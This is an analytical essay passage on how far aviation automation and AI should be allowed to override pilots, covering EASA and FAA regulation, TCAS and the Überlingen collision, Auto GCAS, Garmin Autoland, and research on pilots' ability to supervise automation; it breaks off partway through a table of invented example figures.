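A conventional assessment counts only the two accidents the system causes. The credit rightly also counts the ten it prevents, because a regulator that ignores them may keep a useful system out of service and leave people to die in accidents it would have prevented. The credit also partly answers the objection that pilots' associations would exclude software even if it made fewer mistakes than pilots.

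But prevented accidents are hard to count, as with Airbus's figure for runway overruns. The credit is also somewhat circular, because the estimate of ten prevented accidents assumes that the system works, while the credit lets the developer supply less evidence that it does. If the system prevented only one in ten accidents instead of half, it would prevent two and cause two, leaving no net benefit.

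According to the essay, developers could also gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights to collect data. At decision height, a shadow system could compare what it would have done with what the pilots did. This would reveal disagreements, but engineers would still have to work out which decision was right. Shadow operations would also not show how pilots behave once they know the software is making the decision.

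### The law in Europe

The concept papers are guidance, and none of the levels is legally binding yet. EASA's first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposed rules prepare for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3.

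The proposal is also general. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a company that makes flight simulators and trains pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal sets high-level requirements for all sectors and leaves existing sector rules unchanged. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal, which will apply those requirements to each field, in 2026. In September 2026, Ryan described it as still to come.

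Both proposals follow from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. This is a weaker duty than meeting the requirements, so Europe's aviation rules could probably depart from Article 14's wording if there were good safety reasons. The essay on Issue 03 overstates the duty when it says that Article 108 orders EASA to include the requirements in aviation rules.

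EASA has still treated Article 14 as a real constraint. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of 2024 slides by Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, puts both 3A and 3B within the planned scope of Issue 03. It also shows a possible further level for "autonomous AI", marked with a question mark, which EASA would work on only if it was acceptable for high-risk AI under Article 14. EASA therefore planned to cover unsupervised operation at 3B, although it is not obvious how people can oversee a system when no one is involved.

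### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also makes an incremental approach one of its guiding principles. The agency would start with uses where failure does less harm and apply what it learns to riskier ones. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use.

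EASA's main scale measures how much authority a system has, with a separate limit on the harm its failure could do. The FAA orders its steps mainly by risk and experience, which fits its advice to airlines not to rank their procedures by rigid levels of automation. The FAA's approach avoids arguments about whether a system is Level 2A or 2B, but leaves developers less sure what they would have to prove before their software could take over a decision from a pilot.

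The agencies also disagree about language. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA writes of teaming, collaboration and shared awareness, although it notes that AI systems don't literally have situation awareness. The choice of words could matter after an accident, because calling the software a team member invites people to assign it some of the blame, when only people and companies can answer for what it did.

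### Whether a machine can do the overseeing

Delegating oversight to a device could make flying safer, though it would not be human oversight. A device can watch for hours without getting bored and react in a fraction of a second. It could meet much of the definition of oversight, because it would monitor the system and have the time and means to correct it. It would only partly meet the knowledge requirement, because it could check only for problems its designers had thought of.

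How much a second device catches would depend on how it works. A simple one that compares the aircraft's position with a map could stop an approach to a taxiway, but it would not detect a lorry parked on the runway. A camera-based device might detect the lorry, but if its developers had trained it on the same images as the main system, both might miss the lorry for the same reason. Engineers would have to show that the two systems fail independently, which is harder than installing a second device.

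People design the overseeing device, set its limits and review its record, so a defender of the idea could say that they remain in charge. This resembles the slower oversight that Gaube and colleagues attribute to designers and compliance staff. It is valuable, and aviation already relies on it for engine fuel controls, which no pilot could supervise. But Article 14 asks for people who can oversee a system while it is in use, and on a plain reading a second machine does not meet that requirement. If EASA believes a machine can oversee some tasks better than a person, it would be clearer to say so and defend the exception than to stretch the meaning of human oversight.

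The question of who is responsible would remain. EASA considers the user accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2, as now, and says Level 3 will need separate thought. EASA's 2026 conference paper still lists responsibility under advanced automation among the questions for authorities to ask.

At Level 2B, the pilot already gives up part of the authority but keeps all of the accountability, which is the mismatch that ECA and IFALPA object to.

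### The work left to the pilot

Critics can argue that a gradual transfer of authority takes pilots through stages that give them the jobs people do worst. Pilots at Level 1 still do the task and stay in practice, and at Level 3B nobody expects them to do anything. At the levels in between, they have to monitor a system that is nearly always right and notice its rare errors, or take over at short notice after an alert.

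Auto-taxi illustrates the difficulty. Boeing expects it to reduce the crew's workload because one pilot would monitor the taxiing rather than steer. But to check every decision, that pilot would still have to follow the clearance, find the taxiways and look for obstacles, which is most of the work of taxiing. The system would therefore save little effort unless the pilot checked less, in which case the pilot would formally have full authority under Level 2A but exercise little of it. After hundreds of uneventful trips, a pilot on a quiet taxiway seems more likely to check less than to check everything.

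As landing software improves, pilots get fewer chances to practise checking it. Suppose a system makes one wrong landing decision in 10,000. A pilot who makes 200 landings a year would meet a wrong decision about once in 50 years, so many pilots would never see one outside a simulator. But an airline that makes 1,000 landings a day would have one about every ten days. It would still need its pilots to catch these mistakes, although hardly any pilots would have caught one before.

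The middle steps can also produce misleading evidence. A good safety record at Level 2A is the result of the software and the pilots working together, but before moving to Level 3, a regulator needs to know how the software would have performed alone. It could find out only if airlines recorded each time a pilot overruled the system and investigated whether the pilot was right. ALPA says that no reporting system does this for today's automation. Unless that changes, regulators could become confident in moving to the next step without the evidence that is supposed to justify it.

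None of this makes a sudden jump to full automation safer. At Level 2 a pilot can still catch some mistakes. A regulator can also withdraw approval for a Level 2 function while the aircraft keeps flying with its pilots, which would be difficult once airlines had reduced their crews. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and tells other authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but the safety of the steps depends on regulators rejecting any system that tests show pilots cannot supervise, even if the software itself performs well.

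Regulators could also transfer authority in steps without making pilots share each decision with the software. They could give a system full authority over one narrow task, in conditions where developers have tested it thoroughly, and then widen the conditions. An auto-taxi system might first operate alone on a closed route at one airport, with pilots taxiing by hand everywhere else. People would then either do the task themselves or leave it to the system, so nobody would have to spend years watching for rare mistakes.

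## The case for giving automation the final say on some tasks

Some developers and safety engineers argue that letting the pilot overrule the software adds risk in tasks where a pilot is too slow, may be unconscious or makes more mistakes than the software would. They start from the task, while pilots' associations and EASA mostly ask how much of the pilot's authority automation should share.

This argument does not require perfect software. A pilot's veto does good when it stops a wrong action and harm when it stops a right one, so it is worth having only if

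wrong actions stopped × harm each would have done > right actions stopped × harm each would have prevented

A hypothetical system orders 1,000 climbs to avoid collisions, and 100 of them are unnecessary. Pilots show quite good judgement, vetoing 80 of the unnecessary climbs and only 45 of the 900 necessary ones. If an unnecessary climb does one unit of harm and a necessary one prevents 100, the vetoes prevent 80 units of harm but allow 4,500.

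Pilots would do worse if they had too little time to tell necessary climbs from needless ones. If they could not tell them apart at all, they would veto the same share of both. The veto would then help only if the needless climbs did more harm in total than the necessary ones prevented, and a system like that should not be ordering climbs at all. So when pilots cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, they should either always obey the system or not use it. This is a strong argument for machine authority, but it depends on knowing how often the software is wrong, which is much easier to establish for tasks that rely on measured quantities.

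Supporters can point to three systems in service: one that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, and an emergency system that lands small aircraft. A conscious pilot can override all three. They are therefore precedents for automation that acts without permission or that pilots have a duty to obey, but not for automation that nobody can stop.

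### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

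Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, without waiting for the pilot.

It does this at the last possible moment. A rough formula shows how late that can be. About 1 g of the pull only holds the aircraft up, which leaves 4 g to bend its path, so

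height needed = speed² × (1 − cos dive angle) ÷ (4 × 9.8)

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second needs about 210 metres of height to pull out. It is losing 125 metres every second, so from that height it would hit the ground in about 1.7 seconds if it kept diving. In a 60-degree dive it needs about 800 metres, which it would lose in about 3.7 seconds. A real system must also allow for rolling upright and for rising ground, but the margin is still far too short for anyone to consider a request for approval.

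The system probably waits because fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. If it pulled up ten seconds early, it would spoil manoeuvres that pilots were about to complete safely, and they would have good reason to switch it off. Waiting also gives the software better evidence, because a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have started by then. Similarly, a crew that has not reacted to a loss of cabin pressure for 15 seconds is probably unconscious. But activating late leaves little room for an error in the map or the aircraft's position.

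Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives one fewer of each, perhaps because it was written at a different time. In one case, a student with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began the recovery, and the student came round and pulled harder. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) appears to describe the same event, and counts it as the fourth confirmed save.

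These are the developers' own counts, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious, which makes the count more convincing than Airbus's count of prevented runway overruns. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths (0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74), but this is a prediction. Lockheed Martin does not report how often the system pulls up needlessly, which is also needed to judge whether a veto does more harm than good.

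A pilot can override Auto GCAS, so the system has the final say only when the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the danger. The software needs little judgement because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. People did most of the interpretation beforehand, when they surveyed the terrain and measured how the aircraft performs.

### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

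Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. It first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to a possible conflict. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

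On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling them and another aircraft from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

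- 50 seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory.
- At 43 seconds, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. Both crews began to descend.
- At 33 seconds, a pilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
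- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.
- At 13 seconds, the Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent. The controller was busy with the third aircraft and did not hear them.
- At 8 seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard. If both crews had begun following TCAS's instructions within five seconds, at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, they would have been roughly 1,500 feet apart vertically when their paths crossed (2 × 25 feet per second × 31 seconds).

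The BFU found that the controller's instruction, although late, would also have prevented the Überlingen collision if TCAS had not acted. Either could have kept the aircraft apart, but they collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. The accident is therefore mainly evidence for having one clear order of priority, rather than evidence that TCAS gave better instructions than the controller.

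There are good reasons to put TCAS at the top of that order. It intervenes only after normal separation has failed, and it coordinates the two aircraft, whereas a controller may not know what instructions the crews have received. Pilots cannot safely choose between TCAS and the controller by looking out of the window. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and judging another aircraft's height or distance at night is almost impossible. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but concluded that in this situation the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

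The rules in 2002 were less clear. ICAO (2022), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, quotes training objectives from 1997 under which pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS over a controller. Other ICAO guidance left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions but also forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes and urged ICAO to make compliance mandatory.

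The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, ICAO's procedures forbid the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions.

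TCAS gives this priority to instructions that sometimes turn out to be needless. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 1,500 feet below another. It would reach the other's height in 30 seconds, so TCAS may intervene even if the autopilot is about to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, because TCAS has no access to the autopilot's target altitude. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, states that nobody can tell during the event whether an advisory is needless. Giving pilots a veto would therefore do no good in such cases.

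In practice, pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded. They classified 38 per cent of advisories as followed and 58 per cent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still responding incorrectly to almost a third. The study could not directly establish how much danger this caused. FlightGlobal reports that poor responses sharply reduced vertical separation too rarely for statistically significant conclusions.

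IFALPA, which wants pilots to be able to override any automation that affects the flight path, joined IFATCA, the controllers' federation, in calling the trend alarming. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reminds pilots and controllers to act promptly and correctly. The two demands are consistent if the override is for exceptional cases, but together they imply that a pilot should not reconsider every instruction from scratch.

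TCAS needs little more judgement than Auto GCAS. It uses heights, distances and rates of climb to choose between up and down. Its designers still had difficulty with crews that did the opposite of what it instructed. TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft over Überlingen descended together, so they never met that condition.

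The system also gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of a mid-air collision in Washington in which only a newer system for helicopters consistently kept the aircraft apart.

### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Garmin's Autoland does much more than the other two systems. If the pilot is unable to fly, it can select an airport, fly there, land and stop the aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It broadcasts by radio what the aircraft is going to do, lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes after touchdown and shuts down the engines.

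Software can choose an airport in a limited way by elimination, even though the task seems to require judgement. It could discard runways that were too short, out of range or too windy for the aircraft, then rank the rest by distance and weather. This method would not account for a lorry blocking the best runway unless somebody had entered that information. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* describes Autoland as a narrow emergency mode with strict limits on how it can deal with traffic, closed runways and controllers' requests to change route.

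Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first use in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

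The aircraft broadcast that its pilot was incapacitated and that it would land in 19 minutes. Another pilot heard a crew member, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic back. It landed safely.

Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, said the pilots could have taken over. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave Autoland on because they faced cloud, icing, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure, and remained ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned. He also blamed the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. Apparently the crew could not let the automation fly while they chose another airport or corrected the message about incapacitation. That message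 misled journalists too. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* later carried an update explaining that the crew had made a conscious decision.

The operator's account is not an independent finding, and it has an interest in defending its pilots. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that US accident investigators were still gathering information to decide whether to investigate. If the account is right, however, the event is a poor precedent for overruling pilots, because the crew used their authority to let the automation continue. Townsley cited the US rule that gives the pilot in command final authority.

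The Blackhawk Group, whose performance centre installed the equipment, called this level of autonomy "operational and proven". The landing showed that it was operational, but one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and two pilots were ready to step in. Autoland's certification testing is better evidence. A passenger who cannot fly also has no good alternative, so Autoland does not have to land better than a healthy pilot to be worth using when there isn't one.

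### The 80 per cent claim

Companies that want to replace pilots often cite the claim that human error causes 80 per cent of accidents. *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, by Wiegmann and Shappell, gives a range of 70 to 80 per cent and cites their own 1996 paper. They present the range as a summary of estimates in the literature. It covers accidents that investigators attribute "at least in part" to human error.

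Those four words make a large difference. Überlingen would count, although missing equipment and contradictory manuals contributed to it. So could the 737 MAX crashes, in which software pushed the planes' noses down. "Human" also includes controllers, mechanics and engineers, who would still make mistakes if airlines removed the pilots. Some studies do attribute accidents to pilots specifically. Rash (2012) reports in *Persistent Problem* that pilot error accounted for 69 per cent of 1,653 US civil helicopter accidents from 2001 to 2010, but helicopters do very different work from airliners.

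*Accident Rates*, on the pilot-run site Code7700, argues that the share of accidents caused by human error has risen because mechanical causes have fallen so far. A high share therefore does not mean that pilots are becoming less safe. Suppose an air force had 100 accidents a year, 60 from human error and 40 from mechanical faults. If better training and engineering cut these to 40 and 10, human error would cause a third fewer accidents, but its share would rise from 60 to 80 per cent.

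As Holbrook and colleagues pointed out, accident counts leave out the malfunctions that pilots fix. They also leave out most of the pilots' own errors. Flight Safety Australia's *The myths of pilot error* (2017) cites studies in which airline pilots made between one and five errors per flight. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would therefore see at least 1,000 errors a day, almost none of which end in an accident. Pilots catch some of their own and each other's errors, and automation catches others.

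For a given kind of flight, the comparison that matters is

change in accidents = new accidents caused by automation + accidents pilots would have prevented − accidents pilots would have caused

The 80 per cent figure helps estimate only the last of the three terms, and the middle one is especially hard to estimate. Developers have a stronger case when they compare people and software on one task. Despite its limits, the radar study of TCAS responses is better evidence for automating that manoeuvre than a statistic covering everything from taxiing to handling storms.

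### Conditions for machine authority

The precedents suggest three conditions under which automation should be able to act without a pilot's approval, and under which pilots should normally let it finish:

- **Time available.** The action has to begin before a person could understand the situation well enough to improve on the decision.
- **Relative reliability.** The software makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people who would otherwise do that task, including when equipment fails.
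- **Cost of a false activation.** A needless action does little harm compared with a missed one, and its effects stay within limits that a pilot can recover from.

A mistaken activation may be tolerable once but not repeatedly. MCAS gave the Lion Air crew more than 20 unwanted nose-down commands. After the first few, a pilot has much better evidence of a fault than after one, so being able to override the system becomes more valuable. This is a reason to keep a disconnect switch even on a system that pilots should usually obey.

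Collision avoidance is a useful test because the last step, flying the manoeuvre, can be automated. On all A350s and A380s, and on newer A320s and A330s, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory. The crew can leave the autopilot engaged and monitor the manoeuvre, or fly it by hand.

The short time available supports giving TCAS the final say, because pilots have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which is enough to follow an instruction but not to investigate it. How often pilots respond wrongly also supports it. EUROCONTROL adds that the autopilot is designed to perform at least as well as manual flying, although this is a requirement and not a comparison of results in service. Following an advisory for 30 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute moves the aircraft 750 feet. That could injure an unbelted passenger or bring the aircraft closer to a third one, but TCAS reassesses the situation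 every second, and a collision would probably kill everyone.

On this evidence, the autopilot should fly resolution advisories by default. The case for preventing pilots from disconnecting it is much weaker, because a stall warning takes priority over TCAS and the crew may know of a fault that the software cannot detect.

Under these conditions, it is harder to justify giving automation the final say on open-ended decisions. A fit crew choosing where to divert may have several minutes, nobody has shown that software chooses better, and a needless diversion to the wrong airport could be dangerous. Autoland makes a similar choice, but it is mainly meant for when no able pilot is available, so it has a much lower standard to meet. Camera-guided landing in fog is harder to judge because it meets the time condition as clearly as TCAS does, but its reliability depends on interpreting an image,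 and a false reading could put the aircraft on the wrong strip of tarmac.

Supporters could reply that even pilots with plenty of time may overrule the software more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If that proved true for diversions, the pilot's veto would do more harm than good there as well. Testing this would require records of pilots' interventions, which, according to ALPA, no reporting system yet keeps.

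## Can pilots supervise automation that perceives and judges?

Pilots can probably supervise some automation that perceives and judges, but only where they have independent information about what it is doing and enough time to use it. The value of their final authority depends on how reliably they catch the software's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with older automation, which controls measured quantities, so applying the findings to software that interprets camera images and speech needs some justification.

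### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for doubt is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with whatever remains.
2. What remains usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
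3. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the overcorrection.
4. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up.
5. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual and less to do, but they have less skill and more to do.

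Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

A computer's decisions are also hard to check. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and weigh more factors, so nobody can check each step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the result, and Bainbridge calls the job of checking it "an impossible task".

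She also suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

None of this shows that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because a system can leave pilots worse at taking over on the rare occasions they must and still prevent more accidents than it causes. Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on scattered studies and does not measure how large these effects are.

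### Losing track of the automation

Later experiments measured part of the problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that reasons from stored rules, and then made the system fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The most likely cause was that they had shifted from working out answers to passively receiving them.

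In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen situation awareness and performance after the automation failed, when people had to do the task themselves. Jamieson and Skraaning call the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable. It calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, from +1 if performance always improved with more automation to −1 if it always got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

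The trade-off looked much sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, but the −0.90 is fragile because only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The results give some support to the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA, who want software to offer options and let pilots choose.

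The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and the results varied considerably. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, awareness tended to improve with more automation, although people reported a higher workload. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. Their doubt seems too strong, since the same pattern appears in some studies of working pilots, but it is a good reason not to apply the experiments' numbers to a cockpit.

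### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and counted errors. Every two minutes or so, they also asked whether the pilots were thinking about the flight.

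Pilots kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Partial automation caused some problems. During a missed approach, pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but from only two of 32 when they flew without the flight director and moved the thrust levers themselves.

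Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the approach. The more serious errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, although the pilots still remembered how to operate the older radio equipment.

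The pilots' minds wandered 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost their navigation skill because they stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish it.

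Research on Airbus pilots is less reassuring about hand-flying. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, selected 57 pilots, nearly all at random, because highly skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. Each flew an approach by hand at the end of a simulated night flight. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the licensing limits, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6.

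The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, partly avoids this problem by comparing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers across both long-haul and short-haul fleets. The fleet predicted performance better than rank did, and recent practice mattered more than total experience.

These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when the course needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used a stricter limit of one dot. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and all 16 had practised flying without these aids early in their training. They may have retained skills that younger pilots never learned as well.

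Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found that they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen also found that the pilots rated their skills more highly than their flying justified. An airline therefore can't rely on pilots' own assessments to find out whether they are ready to take over from the automation.

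The loss of cognitive skills matters more than the loss of manual flying skills when pilots supervise software that perceives and judges, because a pilot has to notice that the software has chosen the wrong strip of tarmac before taking over to land by hand.

### A sudden handover

Casner and colleagues also tested what happens when instruments give false readings without a warning. They disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots, then introduced three faults.

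The first fault affected the pilot's own altimeter, while the others in the cockpit stayed accurate. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, including the five who never checked another altimeter. During the second fault, a false heading, six pilots turned off course.

The third fault was harder because a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in the same way. Comparing displays would not reveal it, so pilots had to infer from other evidence, such as the aircraft's pitch and thrust, that the displayed speed was wrong.

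Again, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 15 still followed the false speed until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

Unreliable airspeed also preceded the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Haslbeck and colleagues cite that crash as a sign of poor manual flying. In Casner's simulator, though, the pilots mainly struggled to decide which readings to believe, and hand-flying practice alone would not have taught them that. The other pilot in the simulator was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions, so the results probably overstate how badly a normal crew would do.

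The experiment also shows that oversight requires more than detecting a fault. A pilot who receives a "check the runway" alert could agree that something is wrong and still keep following the wrong guidance.

### What changes when software perceives and judges

A pilot can check that an autopilot is holding its altitude by comparing two numbers, and can look at a second altimeter if the first seems wrong. A camera system that outlines a runway doesn't give the pilot a number to compare. Satellite navigation could provide a position, and even a rough one would show that the aircraft was about to land at the wrong airport. But a position accurate enough to confirm the outline to within a few metres would be nearly good enough to guide the landing by itself, so the aircraft would have less need for the camera.

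Errors also become harder to see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", as an autopilot does when it disconnects with a loud warning. But when software mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the outline it draws looks much like a correct one. If it mistakes a controller's "one two zero" for "two one zero", the result is still an ordinary heading.

Checking an automated decision can take a pilot as long as making it. To check a recommended diversion, a pilot must know the weather, the runway and the fuel required, and compare them with those for at least one other airport. By then the pilot has more or less made the decision again. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which the computer's help made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

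Perception does not always make supervision harder, however. Bainbridge's impossible task arises when the computer is better than the person, but people are very good at recognising a runway on a clear day. The time and evidence available to a pilot vary a lot from one task to another:

| Task | The pilot's own evidence | Time to check | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a runway in clear weather | The view outside | A glance | The pilot stops looking |
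| Finding a runway in thick fog | Almost none until the last seconds | More than there is | Nothing to compare the image with |
| Following a controller's instruction | What the pilot heard, and the readback | A few seconds | The pilot was not listening |
| Choosing a diversion airport | Weather, fuel and runway data | Minutes, much as for choosing | The pilot considers only the software's choice |

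Pilots are least able to supervise a camera system in fog, where one that could see better than they do would be most useful. In clear weather, they can supervise it well but have little need of it. A developer could therefore collect a long record of successful supervision on clear days that provides little evidence about supervision in fog.

The closest evidence on perception comes from medicine. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall. If the fall does reflect a loss of skill, people can become worse at a visual task that they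 still perform regularly.

Gan and Gan also point to research on automation bias, in which people miss problems that an imperfect aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. This problem is different from lost skill. A pilot who can recognise a taxiway unaided might still accept the software's wrong outline of it because the software has been right so often before.

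### When better software outweighs poorer monitoring

Poorer monitoring does not settle whether a system is less safe, because the pilot may have fewer mistakes to catch. In simplified form,

residual failures = automation failure rate × share of failures the pilot misses

Suppose camera software picks the wrong strip of tarmac on 1,000 of every million approaches, and pilots miss 10 per cent of those mistakes. The following figures are invented to show how changes in the software and the pilots combine:

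| Change | Software errors per million approaches | Share the pilot misses | Errors left |
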